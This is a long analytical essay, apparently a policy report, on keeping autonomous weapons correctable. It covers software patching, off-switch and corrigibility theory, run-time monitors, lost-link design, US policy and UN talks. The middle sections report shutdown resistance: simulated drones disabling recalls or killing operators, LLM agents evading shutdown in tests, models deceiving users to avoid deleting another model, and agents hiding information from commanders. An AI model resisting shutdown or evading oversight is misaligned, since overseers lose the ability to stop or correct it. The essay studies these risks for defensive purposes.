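Software has a large advantage over hardware and people because engineers can copy a correction exactly. Suppose an army keeps 1,000 drones in 20 depots, and a technician in each depot needs ten minutes to connect a drone and load new software. The whole fleet will be corrected in a little over eight hours. Replacing a part that takes two hours to fit would take the same technicians 100 hours. Teaching 1,000 crews a new habit would take even longer, and some would slip back into the old one. The Navy responded to the Gettysburg shootdown with more training, but if a classifier had made the mistake, every ship could have had the same new version within days.

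The argument depends on the drones being in depots or on a network. A drone without a radio can't receive a correction in flight, and a mine may never receive one.

AI tools also shorten the work before distribution. They can find faults in code, as Anthropic's model did while proving properties of software libraries, and they can propose a correction and write tests for it. Such tools should easily find an error like the Patriot's, which came from a few lines of arithmetic on a number that kept growing. If the corrected software had been ready on the day the Israeli data arrived, and transport had still taken ten days, it would have reached Dhahran on 21 February, four days before the attack.

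The Pentagon now encourages this use of AI, within limits. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on an instruction that took effect on 8 September and classes AI-written code as "unverified input" that has to pass the same reviews as other code. A person has to approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security. Project teams also have to record which models and important datasets they used, which would help engineers trace a fault later.

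Human approval will limit how much time AI saves. If engineers need five days to write a correction and 20 to review and test it, an AI tool that writes it in an hour cuts the total from 25 days to just over 20. Automated tests and machine-checked proofs could also shorten the review, but mainly for ordinary code. For a classifier, AI tools can generate difficult test images and help choose training data, but the correction still requires retraining, with all its side effects.

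In a letter on the revision of the directive, Senator Gallego worries that adversaries might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded systems into attacking friendly troops or civilians, so that the host country restricts American use of its bases. A rushed patch could give adversaries an opportunity to do this, particularly if it covers only the variant of a trick that they have already used.

An army can limit the damage from a bad patch by installing it on a few weapons first. If ten of the 200 other bases run the new software for 30 nights without a wrong shot, those 300 clean nights are enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above 1% per base per night. But a patch with a failure rate just below that could still cause nearly two wrong shots a night once all 200 bases had it, and the remaining 190 would have kept the old fault during the month of testing.

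## Goal-seeking agents and the incentive to avoid correction

A simple weapon may be hard to stop because it has no radio, but its software does nothing to prevent people from stopping it. A system that plans towards a goal may also favour actions that make it harder to stop, because being stopped usually lowers its chance of reaching the goal.

Suppose a drone's goal is to destroy a radar. Its software estimates a 90% chance of success if nobody intervenes, and a 10% chance that the crew will call the drone back by radio. With the radio on, the chance of success is 81% (0.9 × 0.9). With the radio off, it is 90%. If the software picks the option with the highest chance of success, it will switch the radio off.

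A drone can try to avoid a recall without malice, self-awareness or fear of death, because its planner treats the recall as an obstacle, like a headwind or a low battery. This can happen only if the drone's model includes the possibility of a recall, at least one of its available actions affects that possibility, and its goal gives no weight to obeying the crew.

### The drone that attacked its operator

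The best-known example of this behaviour is a simulation that never took place. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. An operator had the final say on each strike. According to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), Hamilton said the drone killed the operator for getting in the way and, when its trainers took away points for this, destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's orders.

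The Air Force denied running any such test. Its spokesperson called the story a "hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation", according to Navy Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023). Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton admitted misspeaking and said the idea came from outside the military. Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible.

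The story is therefore not evidence of how real drones behave. It also makes sense only if the software treated the lack of a reply as permission to strike. If the drone needed a "yes" before each strike, killing the operator would have gained it nothing.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue against using penalties to stop a system from avoiding correction. A penalty for one way of avoiding correction leaves the incentive in place, so the system will look for another way that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. It would be better to design a system that has nothing to gain from avoiding correction.

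### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to give a robot an incentive to let a human switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

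Suppose a drone has found a truck that has a 0.8 probability of being a missile launcher and a 0.2 probability of being a civilian lorry. Destroying a launcher is worth +10 to the human, destroying a lorry is worth −20, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). If the human can always tell the difference, deferring to the human is worth 8 on average (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0), because the human permits a strike on a launcher and blocks a strike on a lorry.

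Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of truck it is. The good strike goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth:

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This equals 4 when e is one third. Above that, the drone does better by its own calculation if it doesn't ask.

| Human's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Better choice |
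|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | Defer |
| 10% | 6.8 | 4 | Defer |
| 33.3% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | Act |

At 50%, the human's answer is no better than a coin toss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to lightning striking the robot at random, which gives the robot no information about whether its plan was good.

In this example, the drone gains by bypassing its crew only if the crew wrongly blocks too many strikes, not if it wrongly approves too many. If the crew never blocked a strike on a real launcher but approved strikes on 90% of civilian lorries, deferring to it would be worth 4.4, still slightly more than acting alone. If it blocked every strike on a lorry but also 60% of strikes on launchers, deferring would be worth only 3.2, less than acting alone.

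Delay also lowers the value of deferring. If the launcher may drive away while the drone waits, destroying it might be worth only 6 by the time the human answers. With an error rate of 10%, deferring would then be worth 3.92, and the drone would act.

The effect of a poor link depends on what the drone does when it gets no answer. If it holds fire and half the messages fail to arrive, deferring even to a human who makes no mistakes is worth 4, the same as acting without asking, and any worse link would make acting the better choice. If it strikes instead, deferring over the same link is worth 6, so the drone still gains by asking. Holding fire is usually the safer rule for civilians, but it gives this kind of planner a stronger reason not to ask.

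Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad. But a robot that is certain its plan is good does better by acting if there is any chance that the human will wrongly say "no". Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the drone put the probability of a launcher at 0.95 instead of 0.8, acting would become the better choice once the human error rate reached just under 10%. A drone might therefore fail to ask when it most needs human correction, because its neural network is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image.

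Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot lost more of its usefulness this way when it had more actions to choose from. That supports the claim that more self-reliant systems are harder to correct, though only within a simple model.

The off-switch game has a single round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of further information. With other sources, a robot might do best to disable its off switch, gather information and then decide for itself. The paper also assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which may not hold for a crew with a minute to identify an aircraft. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption about mistakes and solves the game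 for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot may have.

The most demanding assumption is that the robot is trying to do what the human wants. A drone whose only goal is to destroy radars is uncertain about where the radars are but not about whether to destroy them, so an order to stop gives it no reason to change its plan.

### Corrigible agents and the stop button

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with people's attempts to correct it, or at least tolerates them. A corrigible agent lets its programmers change it or turn it off and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also repairs its safety devices if they break, or reports the damage, and makes sure people can still correct any new systems it builds.

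They then ask whether a reward for shutting down could produce such an agent. Suppose a drone gets a reward of 10 for completing its mission, and there is a 30% chance that the crew will press a stop button. If the reward for stopping is 2, the drone's expected reward is 7.6 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2), and it would give up almost 2.4 to disable the button. If the reward for stopping is 20, its expected reward is 13, and it would gain by getting the crew to press the button, perhaps by behaving dangerously.

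A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. In this example, both outcomes would be worth 10. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button and won't give up any reward just to make a press more or less likely. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value, that it acts only once before the button can be pressed and once after, and that someone has defined "shutting down" precisely.

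Even with these assumptions, the method fails in two ways. One is that the agent won't give up anything to make sure that the systems it creates also obey the button. This would matter for a planner like Scout AI's Fury, which assigns tasks to smaller models on other vehicles. If the planner wrote new software for those vehicles, the planner might stop on command while the vehicles kept going.

The agent also chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose its mission is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent leaves the outcome to chance, the mission is worth 5 on average. But if it builds a device that presses the button on tails, it counts only the cases without a press, which are all heads, and so values this plan at 10. It therefore arranges its own shutdown whenever things go badly, as though this could prevent the bad luck. Soares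 and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody yet had a full solution.

More recent work tries to make agents indifferent to how long they run. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained agents to collect coins in a simple grid world. The agents could lengthen the game by reaching a button, but the researchers rewarded them for showing no preference between a short game and a long one. The agents learned this well and still collected nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had. Thorstad objects that such an agent passes up coins it could have collected in a longer game. A drone trained this way might decide at random whether to recharge, even if it had to recharge to reach its target.

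### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent that learns from rewards can also come to avoid correction without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, meaning only to keep it dry. These interruptions cut the average reward for outdoor work to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

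A drone that learned in service could develop a similar habit. If crews recalled it more often on routes with good radio reception, it would succeed mostly on routes with poor reception, and it might learn to choose those.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. They prove that Q-learning, a standard learning method, is safely interruptible, and that another method, Sarsa, is not but can be made so with a small change. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best available choice next, so the estimate ignores anything a person forces the agent to do instead. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions affect what it learns.

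The proofs for these two methods assume that the agent's world has a limited number of situations, that the agent keeps trying every action in each of them forever, and that its designers have given it the right rewards. No weapon can keep trying every action in every situation. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Companies often use such methods to train language models.

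A safely interruptible agent learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it doesn't prepare for interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution, because people would want the agent to leave its work in good order before it is interrupted.

### What AI agents do when told to stop

Researchers have recently begun to test whether AI agents based on language models allow themselves to be shut down. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that a shutdown was coming. According to Thorstad's summary, three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials without an instruction to allow it. Adding that instruction cut the rate to 2% for o3 and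 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

Schlatter and colleagues also found that models obeyed the instruction less often when it appeared in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model, than when it appeared in the user's message. An armed force would probably put permanent safety rules in the system prompt.

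These results don't show that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same kind of test and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. This is reassuring about the models' motives, but it also fits the simple account of the incentive, in which a shutdown is an obstacle to the task. The resistance vanished once the instructions made clear that shutdown came first, but a crew in combat may not always give such clear instructions.

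Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports a similar result with a physical machine. A language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room containing a shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this rarer but did not eliminate it in simulated trials.

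In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of software work and ran 63,000 trials with seven models. Each model could check whether the request came from a trusted operator. On average, the models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the type of work. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3% of trials for every type of work.

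In a smaller experiment, the models had no way to check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also planted false stop requests in files that the models read while working, where the right response was to carry on. The results for tasks on a computer's command line were:

| Model | Did not stop, could check the request | Did not stop, could not check it | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
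| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey an impostor if it cannot check who is giving the command. Weapons have the same problem, because an enemy who can forge a stop command can disarm them. Some of the disobedience in the third column may therefore be reasonable caution.

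In recorded conversations with software developers, 61% of the failures to comply came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so caution doesn't explain all of them. Their stated reasons were often that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. One model treated a budget warning that included an order to stop as a reason to work faster. A model's stated reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour, though.

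Even low rates would matter in a force with hundreds of agents. A military's agents might do better than these models because the military would train and test them for this, or they might do worse because combat is less orderly than software work.

An agent may also have to shut down another agent. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports on a study in which models defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model. Armed forces that plan to have one AI system supervise another should test for this behavior too.

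Thorstad warns against reading too much into such experiments. In the study by Schlatter and colleagues, the models were not doing anything harmful, and most of the resistance that remained after the models were given clear instructions came from one model. A request to stop may also lead an agent to conclude that continuing would be harmful. These are good objections to the claim Thorstad addresses, that AI agents would resist shutdown even when their actions threatened humanity's survival. They are weaker when applied to weapons, because a weapon that ignores a single order for one minute can kill people.

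Complete obedience isn't ideal either. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) points out that trainers teach guide dogs to refuse a command to walk into traffic, and argues that AI systems should sometimes refuse commands too. A weapon that refused to fire on a hospital would be behaving well. Refusing an order to stop is very different, but an agent that can judge when to refuse an order to attack may also wrongly refuse to stop.

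### Do weapons have this incentive?

The main objection to applying this research to weapons is that weapons in service have narrow goals and no model of their operators. Soares and colleagues agree that simple agents are easy to program to shut down at the press of a button. The problem arises only when an agent can consider options such as disabling the button or manipulating the people who might press it.

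By that standard, nearly all current weapons are free of the problem. Mines and the simplest automatic guns are what Lassiter and Bent call reactive systems, which have no internal picture of their surroundings. The Harpy compares radar signals with stored descriptions, which don't include its crew. Even the base's autonomous gun, which does plan, predicts only where flying objects will go and chooses only between firing and waiting, so it can't choose to disable the crew's "hold" switch. Such weapons may still be impossible to stop, but the reason is that they have no radio or there isn't enough time.

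The objection is weaker for weapons that learn from rewards, because the warehouse robot learned to avoid people without having a model of them. However, most learned components in current weapons only recognise targets or steer, and a classifier trained on labelled images gets no reward for avoiding a recall.

Language-model agents are the more important exception. They learn from human writing, so they start with a lot of information about operators, orders and off switches. How much this matters depends on what they can do. A model that only describes images to a crew has little opportunity to prevent correction. One that plans a whole mission from a written order and directs several vehicles has more, especially if it also controls their radio links or writes their software. An agent that breaks into computer networks works with the same kinds of systems its operators would use to stop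 it, and its mission may reward it for staying hidden and keeping its access.

An agent could avoid correction without touching any switch. If it left a doubtful target out of its report to its commander, the commander might never think to stop it. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that their test would miss this, because an agent that talked its operator out of asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

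## Designing weapons so that they can be corrected

Whether people can correct a weapon depends largely on its design. Designers can give operators better ways to intervene, or make the weapon stop by itself when nobody can. Every such measure has a drawback, often that the weapon also fails to attack real targets.

### Limits on time, area, targets and ammunition

The oldest rules of this kind concern weapons at sea, and they required weapons to become harmless without anyone having to notice a failure or send an order. A Hague convention of 1907 banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. An anchored mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose, and a torpedo had to become harmless once it had missed.

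In 1996 governments set numerical limits based on the same idea for land mines, in an amended protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. At least 90% of the anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, for example when a battery it needs runs down. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

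Out of 10,000 mines, then, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. The backup can therefore fail in only 1% of the mines whose self-destruct mechanism has failed, which is realistic only if the same fault rarely disables both. A battery works well as the backup because if it dies early, it may stop the self-destruct timer, but it also disarms the mine. People clearing the field still can't tell the 10 live mines from the 990 dead ones, so they have to treat all 1,000 as live.

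Time limits are less selective for a weapon that searches. If objects that fool a Harpy's seeker turn up once every ten hours on average, a 30-minute limit would cut the Harpy's chance of meeting one from 22% to about 5%, but it would also cut the time for finding a real radar by four fifths. An area limit can be more selective. If the crew know that allied radars stand in the eastern half of the region, they can close that half to the Harpy and give up only the chance to attack enemy radars there.

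Time and area also depend on each other, because information about a target goes out of date. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft found 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may hunt them down one by one. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it started, an area of 314 square kilometres. If the swarm arrived after five minutes, the area would be about 20 square kilometres and would contain far fewer other vehicles. For the swarm to arrive that soon, an army would have to keep its drones close to the front, where an enemy can hit them.

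Limits on ammunition reduce the damage a faulty weapon can do. If a lock holds back six of a drone's eight missiles until the crew sends a code, a faulty drone without a radio link can fire only two missiles at wrong targets, and 50 drones with the same fault can fire 100 instead of 400. A working drone that has lost its link also has to stop after two missiles.

A limit on target types is weaker than the other limits because it depends on the seeker or classifier, which may be the part at fault. A timer, or a lock that keeps the missiles from firing, works just as well when the classifier is wrong.

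### What a weapon does when it loses its link

The hour in the 1907 rule began when a person lost control of the mine, so it was in effect an early rule about lost links. Designers of drones have four main choices, and an enemy can take advantage of each:

| Behaviour | Main cost | What an enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The mission fails | Send drones home by jamming them, or follow one to find the base |
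| Circle and wait | The drone burns fuel in a dangerous place | Keep jamming until it runs out of fuel or someone shoots it down |
| Disarm and come down | The army loses a drone, which may land on somebody | Bring down a whole fleet with a jammer |
| Continue | Nobody can call it back | Block the order to stop, then lure the drone with a decoy |

Returning to base also depends on knowing where the base is. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone in 2011, and an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed its link and fed it false satellite positions to make it land in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction, so the episode is poor evidence that false positions brought the drone down, but designers still have to plan for that kind of attack.

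A useful compromise is to let the weapon continue only against a target that a person has already chosen. Just Security reports that early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing contact. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators selected the groups of targets, and the drones could adjust their flight if the signal failed. Jamming is much less useful against such weapons, but while the signal is jammed, the operators still can't call off the attack if a bus stops beside the target.

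The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons made this compromise a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. If they lost contact, they could engage only targets that an operator had already selected. The 2023 version has no such clause, although it still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected.

Designers can also replace the order to stop with a permission to continue. The drone attacks only as long as it keeps receiving permission, so jamming makes it hold fire. Suppose the crew sends a permission every ten seconds, jamming blocks 80% of messages at random, and the drone holds fire after two minutes without one. It will miss all 12 messages in a two-minute period about 7% of the time (0.8^12). If the designers allow five minutes, it will miss all 30 messages only about 0.1% of the time, but a faulty drone can then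 keep attacking for five minutes after the crew stops sending. The messages also need digital signatures and serial numbers, because otherwise an enemy could replay old permissions to a drone that had begun attacking its own side.

Real jamming often blocks every message for long periods, and then no choice of time limit helps. An army that adopts this design has to accept that its drones will sometimes stop during a battle.

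### A simple monitor for a complex controller

Run-time assurance lets people use a complex program without trusting it completely. A much simpler program monitors it. When the complex program is about to break a rule, the monitor disconnects it and hands control to a backup that does something safe, such as braking.

Suppose a rotor drone must stay inside an area that its operators have drawn on a map. Its planner, which contains a large neural network, is chasing a truck towards the boundary at 30 metres per second. The backup can slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second. Ten times a second, the monitor goes through these steps:

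1. Read the position and speed from sensors that the planner can't alter.
2. Work out how much room the drone needs to stop. Braking takes 90 metres (30² / (2 × 5)). Add 9 metres for a delay of 0.3 seconds before the brakes act, which includes the wait for the next check, and 11 metres for errors in the position. The total is 110 metres.
3. Compare this with the distance to the boundary. At 400 metres, leave the planner in control.
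4. At 110 metres, disconnect the planner and start the backup, which brakes until the drone stops inside the boundary.
5. Return control to the planner only when the drone is 200 metres inside and moving slowly, so that the two programs don't keep taking over from each other at the edge.

The monitor checks whether the drone could still stop before the line if the planner flew on until the next check. If the monitor always hands over control before it is too late to stop, the drone can't cross the line, whatever the planner does. Engineers can prove this mathematically because it involves only a few numbers and simple arithmetic.

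The proof of the boundary rule remains valid if engineers retrain the planner or replace it with a language model, so they can repair the planner without redoing the proof. Run-time assurance also makes the weapon easier to predict and faster to stop. It could help with agents that have an incentive to avoid a recall, because if the monitor runs on its own processor and controls the radio, the planner has no command for switching the radio off.

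The drawback in this example is that the drone can't fly at full speed in a strip 110 metres wide, and a truck that reaches the boundary will escape. The proof also rests on assumptions about the drone's surroundings. A strong tailwind could lengthen the braking distance. If an enemy's false satellite signals shift the drone's calculated position by 500 metres, the monitor will enforce a boundary in the wrong place.

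A more basic limit is that the rule has to concern something a simple program can measure. A monitor can enforce "stay inside this area", but to enforce "do not attack civilians" it would have to recognise civilians, which would require a classifier as complex as the one it was supposed to check. The backup also needs a safe action to take. A drone can brake, but a battery under missile attack may have no safe option, since both firing and holding fire can kill people.

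### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The best record of a machine correcting a failure comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 fighters, which takes over from the pilot. It works much like run-time assurance, with the pilot in place of the complex program. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot is about to run out of room to pull up, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up hard and returns control to the pilot.

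According to Defence Blog, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a head-up display video in which the system rescues a pilot who has passed out.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page is undated, so the total may be higher now. AFRL also states that 75% of F-16 deaths come from pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98% is the developer's own estimate, and counting a "save" requires judging that the pilot would not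 have recovered alone, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious. AFRL reports that the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety recommended wider use of collision-avoidance systems.

Auto GCAS detects a failure and corrects it within seconds, which a supervisor on the ground could hardly do. But this doesn't show that a machine would be as good at choosing targets. The ground is mapped, doesn't move and isn't disguised. Pilots also don't want to hit it, so the designers didn't have to guess their intentions. A vehicle that looks like an enemy's may not be one, and whether to attack a target may depend on who is standing nearby.

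A needless shot is also much worse than a needless pull-up, because it may kill someone rather than just spoil a manoeuvre. If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless pull-up, the pull-up system should intervene whenever the chance of a crash is above about 1 in 10,000. Following that rule alone would interrupt pilots constantly, and those who fly low on purpose would switch the system off, so its designers made it wait until almost the last moment.

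Machines can also detect some of their own faults. If three altimeters read 505, 510 and 890 metres, the software can ignore the third and report it for repair. Software can also check whether it is still being used as its designers expected. An alarm after eight hours of running could have prompted the Patriot crew at Dhahran to restart the system, and the programmers could have added that alarm without knowing about the clock error. Self-checks are much less useful when every part gives the same wrong answer. If three cameras send their pictures to the same classifier, an object it mislabels in one picture will probably get the same wrong label in the other two.

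### People in the decision

A person who approves each shot can limit the damage from a faulty weapon, but this largely depends on how firmly the design requires the approval. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole attack by themselves. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator still had to decide whether each attack went ahead. If only a setting or a written procedure imposes this requirement, an army under pressure can quickly remove it. To make it last, designers could build a separate circuit that arms the warhead only when it receives a signed message. Many commanders would object because a jammed drone would then be unable to attack.

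Approval also takes people's time. If 50 drones each report a possible target every ten minutes, five requests arrive per minute. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each can handle three per minute, so the force needs at least two operators, and more if the requests come in bursts. With only one operator, the queue grows until that person starts approving targets without looking properly.

Advocates of human-machine teams want to divide the work according to what each does well. The machine searches, tracks and aims, while a person supplies context and acts as a fail-safe. Much of this idea's early appeal came from chess. In the mid-2000s, amateurs using ordinary chess programs could beat a stronger program playing alone, but programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little.

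Unlike a chess program, a weapon has incomplete information about its situation. Designers of human-machine teams should therefore give the person a source of information that doesn't pass through the machine, such as a second sensor or a direct line to nearby units. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no good independent source.

### Recorders and gradual fielding

Event recorders help people understand a failure and repair it, and storing the data is cheap. If the base's camera produces 921,600 one-byte numbers per image, recording ten images a second for ten minutes takes about 5.5 gigabytes before compression.

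Getting the record back is difficult. A loitering munition destroys its recorder along with the target, so it would have to transmit the record before it strikes. One uncompressed image takes more than seven seconds to send at one megabit per second, or under a second if the software compresses it to a tenth of its size. Transmitting can also reveal the weapon's position. If an enemy recovers a recorder from a crashed drone, the stored images and scores may show which objects fool the classifier, so the data needs encryption.

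Fielding a weapon gradually lets engineers find faults while it can still do little damage. The base's gun could begin in "shadow mode", in which the software tracks real objects and records when it would have fired, but can't fire. If it tracks 3,000 harmless objects and never records that it would have fired at one, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 1 in 1,000 for similar objects. As evidence accumulates, the army could let the gun fire with human approval, later let it fire under human supervision, and install it at more bases.

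Shadow mode can't show how the gun would respond to tricks an enemy is saving for a war. It also takes months. An army that is already losing soldiers to drones may reasonably decide that the delay would kill more people than the gun's faults would.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense directive requires several of these measures. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operators intend. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A weapon whose communications are jammed can't get that input, so on a plain reading it has to break off.

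Operators must also have controls they can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An operator-supervised weapon must let people end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

None of this amounts to a general requirement for human approval or a radio link. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons and that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. A munition that nobody can recall could probably satisfy the directive if it searched a small enough area for a short enough time. That is defensible, since built-in limits work under jamming and radio links may not, but it leaves operators relying entirely on what they know at launch.

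The directive also leaves the acceptable level of risk open. Under it, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never attacking. This is sensible for a military, but unlike the mines protocol, the directive gives designers no figure to aim for.

Weapons without an exemption need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The early review helps because a separate monitor or recorder is much easier to add to a design than to a finished weapon. The reviews can be waived for urgent military need, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records an enacted provision on notifying Congress of these waivers.

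### Whether "governable" still stands

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that systems should be "governable". Such systems must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that misbehaves. The 2023 directive requires weapons with AI to follow these principles. No revised directive has appeared, so the requirement formally remains in force.

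Political support for it has weakened. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy to accelerate "America's Military AI Dominance". Defense One (2026) reports that the strategy treats "responsible AI" and ethical considerations as "blockers" to remove. According to Arms Control Today, the strategy also implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

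The White House memorandum of June 2026 partly points the other way. It requires AI for national security to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. The idea behind "governable" has thus survived the argument over responsible AI, but in a vaguer form. A software update next month could count as corrective action, whereas the 2020 principle specifically calls for the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, so it matters a good deal whether the next directive keeps the 2020 wording.

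Principles also need people to apply them. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the memorandum leaves accountability with the military chain of command rather than outside regulators. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) summarises a GAO audit that found the Pentagon's AI oversight office 70% understaffed and nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the cuts to the testing director's office.

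### Control in the UN talks

The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons supports many of the same measures. In its 2023 report, the group advised states, where necessary, to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and to train its operators. The elements it agreed in September 2026 add a general requirement for human judgement and control.

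Governments disagree about how much control to demand. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares their wording. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". NATO's principles use the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a British policy uses "appropriate human oversight". The wording of a future treaty could determine whether a Harpy is lawful. A crew that only sets limits before launch may be exercising appropriate judgement, but some governments would say the crew has no meaningful control once the weapon is in the air.

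In November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide, among other things, whether to start negotiating a treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Supporters argued that existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and cited its earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

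The convention works by consensus, so a single opponent can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how Russia held up the agenda on the first day and at the end rejected the word "negotiate". The parties instead agreed to give the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will decide later whether the instrument will be binding.

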